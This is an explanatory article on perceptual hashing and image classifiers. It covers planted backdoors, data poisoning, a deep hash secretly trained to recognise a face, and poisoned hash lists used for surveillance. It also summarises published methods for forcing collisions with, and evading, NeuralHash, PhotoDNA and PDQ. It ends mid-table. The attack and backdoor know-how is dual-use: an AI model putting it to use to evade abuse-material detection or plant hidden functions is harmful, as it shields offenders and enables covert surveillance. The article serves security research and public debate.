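# Backdoors and hidden functionality in perceptual hashing and image classification models

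## How image matching works and where a hidden function can sit

Perceptual hashing is a technique for recognising copies of known pictures. A program computes a short code, the perceptual hash, from each image and compares it with a stored list. Images that look alike get equal or close codes. Online services use the technique to find child sexual abuse material (CSAM), terrorist propaganda and intimate pictures shared without consent. Image classifiers instead assign a picture to one of a fixed set of categories.

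Whoever builds an image-matching system, or supplies the list it matches against, can give it a function that its users don't know about. Where that function could sit depends on how the system's parts connect.

### Exact and perceptual hashes

A cryptographic hash such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a short string of bits, and the smallest change to the file produces a string that looks nothing like the old one. *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), from the British communications regulator Ofcom, calls this the "avalanche effect". It makes cryptographic hashes very good at showing that two files are identical but nearly useless for finding a picture that somebody has re-saved, because one changed pixel is enough to lose the match. Most such changes are innocent, because software converts formats, shrinks files and recompresses photographs when people share them.

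With a perceptual hash, by contrast, a small change to the picture changes few bits or none. The hash measures the similarity of whole images, so, as Ofcom explains, two very similar photographs of different hamburgers may match, while two very different photographs of the same hamburger should not. Jain, Creţu and colleagues (2023), in *Deep perceptual hashing algorithms with hidden dual purpose*, report the argument from supporters of scanning that the privacy risk stays small because the technology can only detect copies of known illegal content. They then set out to show that a modern hash can do more than that.

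### From picture to match

*Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, by Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, describes the steps that most perceptual hashes follow. The program resizes the image to fixed dimensions and often removes the colour. It then extracts features, which are numbers that describe properties such as brightness or edges. Finally, it converts them into bits to form the hash and compares it with other hashes.

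Ofcom describes a very simple image hash. The algorithm converts a photograph to greyscale, shrinks it, divides it into a five-by-five grid, and averages the brightness in each cell. A cell brighter than the average of all the cells gets a 1, any other cell gets a 0, and the 25 digits in sequence form the hash. Recompressing the photograph barely changes the cell averages, so the digits mostly stay the same.

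For hashes made of bits, the usual measure of difference is the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two strings disagree. Some hashes are lists of ordinary numbers instead, and for these the usual choice is the Euclidean distance: square the difference at each position, add the squares up, and take the root. Hooda, Labunets and colleagues (2024), in *Experimental Analyses of the Physical Surveillance Risks in Client-Side Content Scanning*, reduce a whole scanning system to four components: a hash function $P$, a distance $D$, a matching threshold $t$ and a hash list $C$. The system flags an image $X$ if

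$$D(P(X), c) \le t \quad \text{for at least one } c \in C.$$

Because the system flags any image that matches at least one entry on the list, a new entry can add images to the flagged set but cannot remove any.

Suppose that hashes have only 8 bits, the list holds the single entry 10110010, and the threshold is 2.

| Image | Hash | Differing bits | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recompressed copy of the listed image | 10110110 | 1 | Match, correctly |
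| Unrelated photograph | 01101011 | 5 | No match, correctly |
| Different-looking picture with a similar code | 10010011 | 2 | Match, wrongly |
| Heavily edited copy of the listed image | 00111110 | 3 | No match, wrongly |

The different-looking picture is a near-collision because its hash differs from the listed one but falls within the threshold. If the two hashes were equal, it would be a collision. Lowering the threshold to 1 excludes this picture and still catches the recompressed copy. Raising it to 3 catches the heavily edited copy but also makes false matches more likely. Of the 256 possible 8-bit codes, 9 lie within distance 1 of the listed entry, 37 within distance 2 and 93 within distance 3. A picture with a random code would therefore match about one time in seven at a threshold of 2, and more than one time in three at a threshold of 3.

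Real hashes avoid this by being much longer. Facebook's PDQ has 256 bits, so the hashes of two random images should differ in 128 bits on average. According to *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (2019), a test of the company's hashing software, PDQ's designers regard a difference of 30 bits or less as a confident match. *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques* (McKeown and Buchanan, 2022) compared about 50 million random pairs from a collection of a million Flickr photographs. The PDQ hashes differed in half their bits on average, with a standard deviation of about 8 bits, which is almost exactly what 256 independent coin tosses would give. Copies saved as low-quality JPEGs differed from their originals in only two or three bits on average. The closest random pair differed in just 10 bits, which coin tosses would practically never produce. Perhaps the collection held near-duplicates,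 since the researchers had removed only identical files.

### Hand-designed and deep hashes

Microsoft and Hany Farid of Dartmouth College developed PhotoDNA in 2009, and it remains the standard tool for finding known CSAM. It divides an image into squares and records roughly how strong the edges in each square are. Microsoft has never published the algorithm, but *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function* (Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, 2026) mathematically describes a function whose outputs equal PhotoDNA's on a large set of test images. The function is piecewise linear and uses only the sum of each pixel's red, green and blue values. PDQ, which Facebook announced in *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019), breaks a small grey version of the image into waves of different frequencies and derives the bits of its hash from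 them. People chose every step of both algorithms by hand, and neither involves training.

A deep perceptual hash replaces the hand-chosen features with a neural network. The network turns an image into an embedding, a list of numbers that have no meaning individually. For example, Jain and colleagues made two edited copies of every training picture and trained the network to place the embeddings of copies of the same picture close together and those of different pictures far apart.

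A system can use the embedding directly as the hash or convert it to bits with locality-sensitive hashing, a family of methods that give similar inputs similar codes. NeuralHash, which Apple designed for a 2021 proposal to scan photographs on its customers' devices, does the latter. *Exploiting and Defending Against the Approximate Linearity of Apple's NeuralHash* (2022) describes its network as producing 128 numbers, which define a point in 128-dimensional space. Each of 96 random hyperplanes divides that space in two and sets one bit of the hash, which is 1 if the point lies on the hyperplane's positive side and 0 otherwise.

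Random cuts preserve similarity because they are less likely to separate embeddings that point in similar directions. If the angle between two embeddings, measured at the origin, is $\theta$, a random hyperplane through the origin separates them with probability $\theta/180°$. With $k$ hyperplanes, the expected Hamming distance is therefore $k\theta/180°$. At 15 degrees, two 96-bit hashes differ in 8 bits on average. At 90 degrees they differ in 48 on average, as two random bit strings would. McKeown and Buchanan found that NeuralHash codes of random image pairs differ in almost exactly half their bits.

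Reducing an embedding to bits loses some information. Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026), in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, tested a general-purpose vision network with its full embedding and with 256 bits computed from it using random hyperplanes. Matching with the full embedding found 61.2% of edited copies, compared with 51.9% for the bits.

Deep hashes are attractive because they find more copies. The same benchmark applied 35 edits to photographs from a registry of nearly 99,000 product images, with thresholds set so that about one unrelated pair in ten million would match. PDQ found 49.5% of the edited copies, and the best network trained for copy detection found 75.5%. Compression and rescaling had little effect on either kind of hash. The gap comes mostly from cropping and rotation, which move everything in the frame.

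That gain comes with a system that is harder to check. A reader can go through PDQ's published code line by line, and a function as simple as the one Deryck and colleagues describe leaves little room for hidden functionality. A network has millions of parameters set by training, and nobody can tell its purpose by reading them.

An image classifier is also a trained network, but it computes a score for each of a fixed set of labels, such as "dog", "lorry" and "bird", and outputs the label with the highest score. It has no hash list, so someone has to retrain the model to make it recognise something new, whereas the operator of a hash system only has to add an entry to the list.

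### What the threshold decides

Recall and the false positive rate measure how well a scanner performs. Recall is the share of target images that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of other images that it flags. Loosening the match threshold raises both. In one comparison by Kazempourradi and colleagues, the system found 60.4% of edited copies at a strict threshold and produced 104 false matches among 26,820 queries with unregistered pictures. At a looser threshold, with the same network and the same follow-up check on candidate matches, it found 79.3% and produced 4,390 false matches.

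No mathematical rule determines the right point on that curve. *Re-purposing Perceptual Hashing based Client Side Scanning for Physical Surveillance* (2022), an earlier version of the study by Hooda and colleagues, sets the threshold where false positives just begin to rise. For PDQ, that was 32.5% of the bits, or about 83 of 256, while PDQ's designers suggest 30. Two services running identical code with different thresholds could flag very different sets of pictures.

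A longer list also needs a stricter threshold to keep false matches equally rare. If a harmless image has a probability $p$ of matching any one entry and the list has $N$ entries, the expected number of false matches per image is $Np$. The total number of false matches also grows with traffic. Jain and colleagues put the number of images that people share daily over large encrypted platforms at 4.5 billion, so one false flag per million images would mean 4,500 a day.

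The published error rates for deployed systems are far lower than that, and poorly documented. The European Commission told the EU Parliament and Council in 2023 that PhotoDNA's false positive rate was at most 1 in 50 billion. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel traced the figure to a 2019 report by Farid, which does not explain how he arrived at it. *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA* cites a claim by the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) that the rate is less than 1 in a trillion, but cautions that this figure may mix measurement with mathematical assumptions.

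### Who holds which part

Hooda and colleagues distinguish three parties in ordinary operation. A curator, such as NCMEC or the Internet Watch Foundation in the UK, collects illegal images and computes their hashes. A service provider checks its users' pictures against these hashes and may have staff review any matches. Law enforcement receives the confirmed cases.

In server-side scanning, the provider matches images on its own machines, so it must be able to read them. End-to-end encryption prevents this. Client-side scanning checks images on the user's device before they are encrypted, so the hash function and some protected form of the list must be on the device too. Ofcom points out that attackers can then extract parts of the system by reverse engineering, and that the provider has more trouble detecting and countering them than it would on its own server. Researchers get the same access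 to the hash function but learn much less from the list, which consists of opaque codes for images that are often illegal to possess.

### Four ways a match can go wrong on purpose

Discussions of tampering often run together four things that differ in who has to be dishonest and in what that person changes.

| Case | Who must be dishonest | What changes | Images that set it off |
|---|---|---|---|
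| Adversarial image | A user or outsider | Only the image | Images altered to fool this model |
| Backdoor with a trigger | The trainer, the model supplier or a contributor of training data | The model | Images containing the trigger |
| Hidden second task | The model supplier | The model, and for a hash usually a list entry too | Ordinary, unaltered images |
| Poisoned hash list | The list supplier, or someone who deceives or coerces it | The list | Ordinary images whose hashes fall near the new entries |

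An adversarial image exploits a weakness that nobody planted. The attacker adjusts pixels until a listed picture no longer matches (evasion) or until a harmless one does (a forced collision). Kazempourradi and colleagues found that a white-box attacker, who has full knowledge of the model's internals, could evade every learned hash they attacked by making changes too small to see. An honest supplier can ship a model with this flaw, so a successful attack of this kind is not evidence of a backdoor.

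A backdoor is behaviour that someone deliberately builds into a model and that appears only on inputs they choose. In the best-known form, the model has learned to produce a particular output when the input contains a trigger, such as a small patch in one corner. The person training the model can add the backdoor directly, or an outsider can add it by slipping altered examples into the training data, which is called data poisoning. Because the trigger has to be in the image, this kind of backdoor suits an attacker who controls the images but is not much use for monitoring people who take their own.

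A backdoor can perform a hidden second task on unaltered pictures. Jain and colleagues trained a hash that detected copies as well as before and also recognised one chosen person's face 67% of the time. A scanner flags only images whose hashes are close to an entry on its list, so their attacker, who supplies the model, also has to get one illegal-looking image onto the list.

An attacker can poison the list of hashes without changing the hash function. Hooda and colleagues enlarged a list by about 0.2%, adding hashes close to those of photographs from a particular place. The system then flagged more than 30% of the pictures that users took there. A government might compel the curator to add such hashes. Otherwise, an attacker can invisibly alter an illegal picture until its hash has the wanted value, then submit it; a human reviewer sees illegal material and approves it. The altered picture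 is an adversarial image, but it is used only to get the hash onto the list, and the photographs that later set off the scanner are ordinary ones.

Hooda and colleagues think a state would prefer this route to a backdoored model because the list is secret and its entries tend to stay. Researchers can reverse-engineer a model that is on every phone, and a routine update may remove anything hidden in it.

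## Apple's NeuralHash: forced and accidental collisions

Outsiders have been able to study NeuralHash closely because Apple put it on its customers' devices. Their findings apply to the hash as Apple shipped it and don't depend on anyone having tampered with it.

### The plan and its withdrawal

In August 2021 Apple announced that it would check the photos customers upload to iCloud Photos, its online storage service, for known CSAM. *Security Threat Model Review* (Apple, 2021) describes the process. The phone hashes each photo before upload, compares the hash with an encrypted list, and attaches the encrypted result to the photo. Neither the phone nor Apple's servers can determine whether any single photo matched. Once an account passes a threshold of 30 matches, the servers can decrypt the matching results, each of which includes a low-resolution copy of the photo. The servers then check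 those copies with a second perceptual hash, which Apple keeps secret. Human reviewers look at the copies that this second hash confirms, and Apple reports the account to NCMEC only if they see CSAM.

More than 90 civil society organisations urged Apple to drop its plans, according to New America's *A Technical Explainer on Apple's Concerning Privacy Changes*. Then, on 18 August, a developer using the name Asuhariet Ygvar published a working copy of NeuralHash. The code was already hidden in iOS 14.3, an earlier release of the iPhone's operating system, according to MacRumors' *Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is Not the Version* (2021). A forced collision appeared within hours, and the security blog Educated Guesswork credits it to Cory Cornelius in *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?* Apple replied that Ygvar had found a generic version, not the final one.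 Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, expected the final version to have collisions too.

Apple announced in December 2022 that it had cancelled the plan, but Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel report that NeuralHash is still on all Apple devices, for a purpose Apple hasn't disclosed. They extracted a copy from an iPhone running iOS 16.2. Around the end of 2023, Apple replaced the model on Macs with a new one, again without explanation.

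Two women whose childhood abuse images circulated on iCloud sued Apple in 2024, partly for abandoning NeuralHash. Apple said it did so to avoid risks to its users' security and privacy, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 in *美国法院裁定苹果无需为iCloud用户上传内容担责* (2026). A judge dismissed the case in July 2026 and said that protecting children was a job for lawmakers, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Judge dismisses lawsuit against Apple over alleged child sexual abuse material* (2026).

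### The network

*Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2021) gives the most detailed public description of the model. The network is a small modified version of MobileNetV3, a design meant for phones, and has 1.8 million parameters. It takes a colour image resized to 360 by 360 pixels. Apple trained it on edited copies of images, much as Jain and colleagues trained theirs, but has not said which images it used.

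The network $M$ turns an image $x$ into the embedding $M(x)$, and a fixed matrix $B$ turns the embedding into 96 scores, $y = B\,M(x)$, one for each hyperplane. The sign of each score sets one bit of the hash, and its absolute value indicates how far that bit is from flipping.

Scores near zero can make a picture's hash vary between devices. Ygvar warned that the hashes differ slightly because rounding errors add up over more than 200 layers, and that the effect depends on the hardware and software. *Investigating the Risks of Client-Side Scanning for the Use Case NeuralHash*, by Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues, compared a rebuilt copy of the network with a separately extracted one on 100,000 images and found that they disagreed on only one bit of one hash.

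### Forcing a collision

To force a collision, an attacker starts with a harmless picture $x_0$ and a target hash $\hat H$, and looks for a picture $x$ that has the target hash but still looks like $x_0$. Let $s_i$ be $+1$ where the target's $i$-th bit is 1 and $-1$ where it is 0. Leaving out an optional safety margin, the problem that Struppek and colleagues solve is

$$\min_x \; \frac{1}{96}\sum_{i=1}^{96}\max\{0,\,-s_i\,y_i(x)\} \;-\; \lambda\,\mathrm{SSIM}(x,x_0) \quad \text{subject to } H(x)=\hat H.$$

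The sum measures how wrong the hash still is. If the target bit is 1, a score of 1.2 means the bit is right and adds nothing, while a score of −0.4 means the bit is wrong and adds 0.4. SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images and equals 1 when they are identical. The weight $\lambda$ sets how heavily visible damage counts against a solution.

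The attack works on the scores because a small change to one pixel usually shifts them slightly but leaves all 96 bits unchanged. Anyone with the network can calculate how each pixel affects each score, adjust the whole picture slightly, and repeat. Perceptual hashes are vulnerable to this almost by design, as Educated Guesswork points out, because similar images have similar hashes, which lets a search approach the target step by step.

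Struppek and colleagues tested the attack on 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard research collection. In place of a CSAM list, they used the hashes of 20,580 dog photographs. They forced a collision for 90.81% of the pictures, after about 1,200 steps on average. The mean SSIM was 0.96, although many of the altered pictures have patches of odd colour. This was somewhat easier than matching an arbitrary hash, because each picture only had to match the nearest hash on the list. If the hash bits were random and independent, the nearest of the 20,580 hashes would already agree with the picture's own on about 70% of the bits.

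To frame an innocent person with forged images, an attacker would first need a hash from Apple's encrypted list, though anyone who has a listed picture can compute its hash. The victim would have to upload more than 30 of the forged images, which would also have to match under the second hash. Even then, a reviewer would see harmless pictures. Nicholas Weaver, another security researcher, said that attackers could only "annoy Apple's response team with garbage images". The second hash is the least certain of these barriers, because it helps only if pictures that collide under NeuralHash rarely collide under the second hash too. Educated Guesswork said Apple should publish figures on that overlap.

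Struppek and colleagues worry more about an attacker who controls the system. A government could alter a protest image until its hash matches one on the list, release it on social media and wait for supporters to save it. This would require no change to the model or the list, but in Apple's design the reviewers would have to cooperate.

### Evasion and leaked information

Evasion is much easier than a forced collision because any sufficiently different hash will do. Struppek and colleagues changed the hashes of all 10,000 pictures without visible damage, in about five steps on average. When they limited the attack to a few pixels, they still succeeded with 98% of the pictures, altering an average of 21.5 out of 129,600 pixels.

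These attacks counted as successful once a single bit had flipped, which defeats a scanner only if it requires exact matches. MacRumors and Educated Guesswork describe Apple's design as using exact matching, while Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel read Apple's documents as allowing near matches too. The difference hardly matters for evasion, because when Struppek and colleagues required more than half of the bits to flip, they again succeeded with every picture, at a mean SSIM of 0.96.

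Innocent edits also change the hash. On average across 1.28 million images, moderate JPEG compression changed about 2% of the bits, rotating the image by one degree changed more than 5%, and shifting it by 32 pixels in both directions changed about 11%.

The same team tested whether a hash reveals what is in the picture by training a small network to predict an image's category from its 96-bit hash alone. With 1,000 categories, the network was right 4.3% of the time, against 0.1% for random guessing. With 85 broader categories, it was right 8.8% of the time, against 1.2%. It did far better on some categories and correctly classified 52% of website screenshots. One hash therefore reveals little, but thousands of hashes from one phone could give a fair idea of what its owner photographs. Apple's encryption was meant to keep anyone from collecting these hashes.

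### How rare accidental collisions should be

If all 96 bits were independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, two different images would have the same hash with probability $2^{-96}$. But a collection of $N$ images contains $N(N-1)/2$ pairs, any of which could collide. At $N = 2^{48}$, about 281 trillion images and far more than any photo service holds, there are roughly $2^{95}$ pairs, and the chance of at least one collision is about 40%. Cryptographers call this threshold the birthday bound.

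Real hash bits can be skewed. If bit $i$ is 1 in a share $p_i$ of all images, two images agree on it with probability $p_i^2 + (1-p_i)^2$, and on the whole hash, assuming independent bits, with probability

$$P = \prod_{i=1}^{96}\left(p_i^2 + (1-p_i)^2\right).$$

Two random images agree on a hash bit half the time if the bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but 68% of the time if it is 1 in 80% of images. If all 96 bits were that skewed, the first collision would come after about $2^{27}$ images, or 130 million.

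Bits can also depend on one another. Two bits that always have the same value carry only one bit of information, so the formula underestimates how often collisions occur.

### Twelve collisions among celebrity faces

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel measured both effects. They used 202,599 celebrity portraits from the public CelebA collection, the same portraits with various amounts of blur, and an equal number of pictures without people. They included blurred portraits because people who share CSAM often blur faces to hide the perpetrators. The table gives the number of bits that were 1 in fewer than 35% or more than 65% of images, the number of images the formula predicts before the first collision, and the observed result.

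| Images | Skewed bits | Predicted first collision | Observed first collision | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No people | 0 | $2^{47.8}$ | None | 0 |
| Faces | 30 | $2^{43.5}$ | $2^{16.1}$ | 12 |
| Faces, light blur | 39 | $2^{41.1}$ | $2^{15.2}$ | 12 |
| Only the face blurred | 49 | $2^{38.9}$ | $2^{16.1}$ | 6 |
| Faces, medium blur | 51 | $2^{37.5}$ | $2^{12.6}$ | 126 |
| Faces, heavy blur | 61 | $2^{34.1}$ | $2^{11.6}$ | 270 |

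For unblurred faces, the first collision came after about 70,000 images. Skew alone only lowers the prediction to $2^{43.5}$, so most of the shortfall must come from dependence between bits. Among faces, 14% of all pairs of bits agreed less than 40% or more than 60% of the time, compared with 0.2% among pictures without people. Portraits resemble one another, so the network places their embeddings in a small part of its space, where many of the hyperplanes don't separate them.

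The 202,599 portraits form 20.5 billion pairs, so 12 collisions amount to one per 1.7 billion pairs. An ideal hash of about 31 bits would collide at the same rate. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel calculate 30.7 bits using a slightly different method.

They describe these as the first exact natural collisions in NeuralHash, but Brad Dwyer had found two in August 2021, the day after Ygvar's release. Roboflow's *neuralhash collisions* (2021) reports that Dwyer hashed 1.43 million ImageNet pictures and found that a nail collided with a ski, and a hatchet with a nematode worm. That is one collision per 512 billion pairs, a rate about 300 times lower than for the celebrity faces but still far higher than $2^{-96}$. At the ImageNet rate, the 202,599 pictures without people should have produced 0.04 collisions, so finding none is no evidence that NeuralHash comes close to the birthday bound on ordinary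 pictures.

The hash also missed many copies. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel identified at least 4,629 duplicates or near-duplicates among the portraits and report that 64.7% of them did not share a hash with their counterpart. (Their published counts, with 1,559 shared hashes, give 66%.) The near-duplicates included photographs of the same person in a very similar pose, which a tool for finding copies could reasonably treat as different pictures. Accepting near-matching hashes would have caught more of the copies.

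### The same test on PhotoDNA

PhotoDNA's hash has 1,152 bits, twelve times as many as NeuralHash's. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel ran the unblurred portraits through a leaked copy of the program without using knowledge of its internal workings, which other researchers have since exploited. Microsoft has not published PhotoDNA's distance measure or threshold, so the two researchers used the Euclidean distance with thresholds of 150 and 175. Martin Steinebach had recommended that range in an earlier analysis, which found no false matches below a distance of 200.

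| | Threshold 150 | Threshold 175 |
|---|---|---|
| False matches among faces | 1 | 32 |
| Images hashed before the first | $2^{17}$ | $2^{14.6}$ |
| Pairs per false match | 20.5 billion | 640 million |
| Near-duplicates missed | 24.1% | 17.8% |

At a threshold of 175, PhotoDNA produced more false matches per pair than NeuralHash, despite its much longer hash. The single false match at the stricter threshold had a distance of 144, well below any Steinebach had seen, but one match is too few to estimate a rate reliably. Like NeuralHash, PhotoDNA produced no false matches among pictures without people.

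In 2008 Microsoft, NCMEC and Farid required such a tool to wrongly flag at most one image in 50 billion and recognise at least 99% of known images. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel conclude that neither hash meets either requirement. Their evidence on recognition is strong, even if some of the near-duplicates are debatable. Their comparison with the false-match requirement is less direct, because their "false positive rate" is the share of images in a collection that match an unrelated image in the same collection, and this share grows with the size of the collection. For NeuralHash and unblurred faces, they project a rate of 0.06% for a million images and 5.5% for 100 million. A scanner would wrongly flag 5.5% of innocent portraits only if its list held about 100 million portraits of the same kind.

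The findings have nonetheless entered the European debate on scanning private messages. By 1 December 2026, 594 scientists had signed the open letter *Concerns of scientists and researchers Regarding the Proposed Detection Measures* (2026). It cites recent work on PhotoDNA and calls all widely deployed perceptual hashes "considerably less precise and secure than originally claimed". Leblanc-Albarel signed the letter, and Preneel is its press contact for Belgium.

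### One false flag in a trillion

Apple's best-known figure was its estimate that the chance of wrongly flagging any given account was less than one in a trillion per year. Apple first compared 100 million innocent photographs with hashes from NCMEC and got three false matches. It got none from a further 500,000 images of adult pornography. To be safe, Apple then assumed a much higher rate of one false match per million photos, and a photo library larger than any customer's. Educated Guesswork's *More on Apple's Client-side CSAM Scanning* explains that the threshold of 30 matches follows from those assumptions.

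The arithmetic is easy to check. If each of $n$ photos has an independent chance $p$ of a false match, the number of false matches roughly follows a Poisson distribution with mean $np$, and

$$\Pr(\text{at least 30 matches}) \approx \sum_{k=30}^{\infty} e^{-np}\,\frac{(np)^k}{k!}.$$

With $p$ at one in a million, this probability stays below one in a trillion up to about 5.8 million photos. A library of that size would contain five or six false matches on average, so the low probability comes almost entirely from the threshold.

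If the celebrity faces were typical, the risk would be much higher than this calculation suggests. Apple never gave the size of its list, but if it had a million entries, all as similar to a customer's photos as the portraits are to one another, about one photo in 1,700 would match falsely. The risk of an account being wrongly flagged would pass one in a trillion at about 10,000 photos, and an account with 50,000 photos would probably have close to 30 false matches.

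Apple's own test shows that this rate doesn't hold for ordinary photos. It would have produced nearly 60,000 false matches among 100 million photos, but Apple found three. The study therefore doesn't refute the account-level claim, and it states that requiring many matches and adding human review can greatly reduce false reports.

It does undermine the use of one average rate for everybody. Open Privacy's *ftpsi parameters*, an analysis of Apple's figures, objected that nobody outside the company knew what the 100 million test photos showed, and that NeuralHash might not treat all kinds of image alike. It plainly treats faces differently. The formula also assumes that false matches are independent, but people take many pictures of the same face in the same light. If one of them matches by accident, the next is more likely to match, so 30 matches are weaker evidence than the calculation implies.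 Apple's allowance for a worse error rate doesn't account for this dependence.

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel notified Microsoft and Apple before publishing. They report that Microsoft began discussions with them, and that their PhotoDNA results hold for the version in use today. Apple told them that it had reproduced all of their results, acknowledged the problems and was looking into solutions. The replacement model on Macs does not solve the problems, since in the same test it again produced 12 collisions among unblurred faces, and the count for heavily blurred faces rose from 270 to more than 1,000.

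## PhotoDNA and PDQ: attacks and repairs

Apple cancelled its scanning plan, but other companies already use PhotoDNA and PDQ to check billions of their users' pictures every year. Although neither hash contains a neural network, researchers have found ways to fool both, and so far PhotoDNA has proved weaker.

### What the two hashes compute

Microsoft gave the rights to PhotoDNA to NCMEC, which licenses it only to companies that sign a non-disclosure agreement. In 2020 somebody extracted a working copy from forensic software, and it later appeared on GitHub. In *Squint Hard Enough*, Prokos, Fendley and colleagues (2023) attacked that copy and summarised what outsiders had pieced together about the algorithm. PhotoDNA shrinks a picture to 26 by 26 grey pixels and lays a six-by-six grid of overlapping cells over it. In each cell it adds up the changes in brightness between neighbouring pixels,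 separately for the left, right, upward and downward directions. This gives four numbers for each of the 36 cells, or 144 in total. Each number lies between 0 and 255 and takes eight bits, so the hash is 1,152 bits long.

PDQ's code is public. The program takes the brightness of the picture, blurs it and shrinks it to a 64-by-64 grid $X$. It then applies the discrete cosine transform, which JPEG compression also uses, to measure how strongly various wave patterns are present:

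$$Y = M X M^{\mathsf T}, \qquad M_{ij} = \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{64}}\,\cos\!\left(\frac{\pi}{64}\left(j+\tfrac{1}{2}\right)i\right).$$

Here $i$ runs from 1 to 16 and $j$ from 0 to 63, so $Y$ has 256 entries, one for each wave pattern. Starting $i$ at 1 instead of 0 leaves out the picture's overall brightness. Each bit of the hash is 1 if its entry is larger than the median of all 256, so about half the bits in any hash are 1.

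Facebook designed PDQ for its own services, but others have adopted it. Hawkes, Weinert and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools*, found it in the code of Take It Down, an NCMEC website where people can report sexual pictures of themselves taken before they turned 18. The picture stays on the person's device. Only its hash goes to NCMEC, and platforms such as Instagram, TikTok and OnlyFans check new uploads against it. The site received 89,000 hashes in 2023.

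### The first attacks

In *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks* (2022), Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye attacked PDQ and several simpler hashes, but not PhotoDNA. They treated each hash as a black box that they could query without limit. They altered 10,000 ImageNet pictures per hash, and every picture evaded detection at every threshold they tried, except for one picture under one of the simpler hashes. The same group later built a hash with a hidden second task.

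Evading PDQ required the most visible changes to the pictures. Even at a threshold of 90 bits, though, 73% of the pictures evaded detection with a typical change per pixel of no more than a tenth of the brightness range.

A service could try to catch the altered copies by loosening its matching threshold. For a list of 100,000 images and 4.5 billion shared pictures a day, Jain and colleagues estimated that PDQ would wrongly flag about 5 million pictures a day at a threshold of 30 bits and 1.6 billion at 90. The lower figure is probably too high, because two hashes of quite different design gave the same 5 million at their strictest settings, which suggests that all of them were matching the same near-duplicates in ImageNet. The steep rise is believable, since unrelated PDQ hashes rarely differ in fewer than 90 bits but the service would compare each picture with 100,000 hashes. Adding the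 altered copies to the list wouldn't help much either, because the attack could produce a different alteration each time.

Prokos and colleagues extended the work to PhotoDNA and to forced matches. They took 30 random pairs of ImageNet photographs and altered one picture in each pair until its hash matched the other's. They needed only the target's hash, not the target picture. The best version of the attack succeeded on 27 of the pairs for PhotoDNA and all 30 for PDQ. An attack on PhotoDNA took about four hours.

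Those counts depend on generous thresholds. The team set each one just below the smallest distance between any two of 157 unrelated photographs, which for PDQ meant 90 bits, three times what its designers recommend. They could make PDQ hashes collide exactly, but only by covering the pictures in noise. PhotoDNA was easier to attack. The team measured the distance between two PhotoDNA hashes by adding up the absolute differences between their 144 numbers, and set the threshold at 1,800. They got one pair down to 342 with only slight damage to the picture.

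Prokos and colleagues consider human review a poor safeguard in an encrypted service, where the provider was never supposed to see the picture. Users also cannot rely on the match staying inside the company. In 2019, for example, US prosecutors charged Twitter employees with spying on critics of Saudi Arabia.

Attacks have also become faster and more general. In *Atkscopes*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used a single method to fool PhotoDNA, PDQ, NeuralHash and the older pHash, both to evade matching and to force matches.

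### PhotoDNA's weak mathematics

Until 2026, attackers had to find out by trial how PhotoDNA would respond to a change in a picture. That year, Deryck and colleagues published the first mathematical description of PhotoDNA. They call the function they describe "Alleged PhotoDNA". Because it is piecewise linear, the space of possible pictures divides into regions, and within each region every number in the hash is a weighted sum of pixel values. Anyone who has the formula can therefore calculate how a small change to any pixel will affect the hash.

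Linearity also lets an attacker choose among a vast range of changes to a picture that, within one region, have exactly the same effect on the hash, and pick one that looks good. The range is so large because a 400 by 400 picture has 160,000 pixels, while the hash has only 144 numbers. Designers of cryptographic hashes avoid linearity because it gives attackers this choice.

PhotoDNA uses only the sum of a pixel's three colour values, so it treats a pure red pixel (255, 0, 0), a pure blue one (0, 0, 255) and a dark grey one (85, 85, 85) as identical. This makes the hash robust to some colour changes. It also allows two of the three values in every pixel to vary without affecting the hash, as long as the third keeps the sum the same.

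Deryck and colleagues used these weaknesses to produce exact collisions between different-looking pictures, and to alter pictures so that they matched a given hash or escaped matching while looking the same. The attacks took seconds or minutes on a laptop, with success rates at or close to 100%. Earlier attacks had taken hours on parallel machines and reached only near-collisions. The team also ran the attacks on PhotoDNA itself, which matters because identical outputs on a large set of test images don't prove that two functions are the same everywhere. CyberInsider, a security news site, reported in March 2026 that Microsoft had confirmed that at least some of the attacks affect the version now in use.

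Despite these attacks, PhotoDNA still matches known files that people share unaltered. Steinebach, who tested it under normal use and deliberately excluded attacks, considers it an important tool against CSAM.

### Why one team found the hashes robust

In *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks*, Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues (2024) argue that PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash resist black-box attacks well when the attacker faces realistic limits. They also argue that earlier researchers criticised the hashes unfairly by ignoring those limits.

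Their attacker could make about 5,000 queries per picture. The typical change per pixel had to stay below 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 26 of the 255 brightness steps. An evasion counted only if at least 30% of the hash changed, and a forced match counted only if the hash came within 10% of the target. The table compares their best results on 100 ImageNet pictures with the earlier results as they report them.

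| Attack | Hash | Tested by | Queries per picture | Change per pixel | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | PDQ | Jain and colleagues | Up to 8 million | 0.1 | 73% |
| Evasion | PDQ | Madden and colleagues | Up to 5,000 | Below 0.1 | 1% |
| Evasion | PhotoDNA | Prokos and colleagues | 30,000 | 0.2 | 90% |
| Evasion | PhotoDNA | Madden and colleagues | Up to 5,000 | Below 0.1 | 92% |
| Evasion | NeuralHash | Madden and colleagues | Up to 5,000 | Below 0.1 | 28% |
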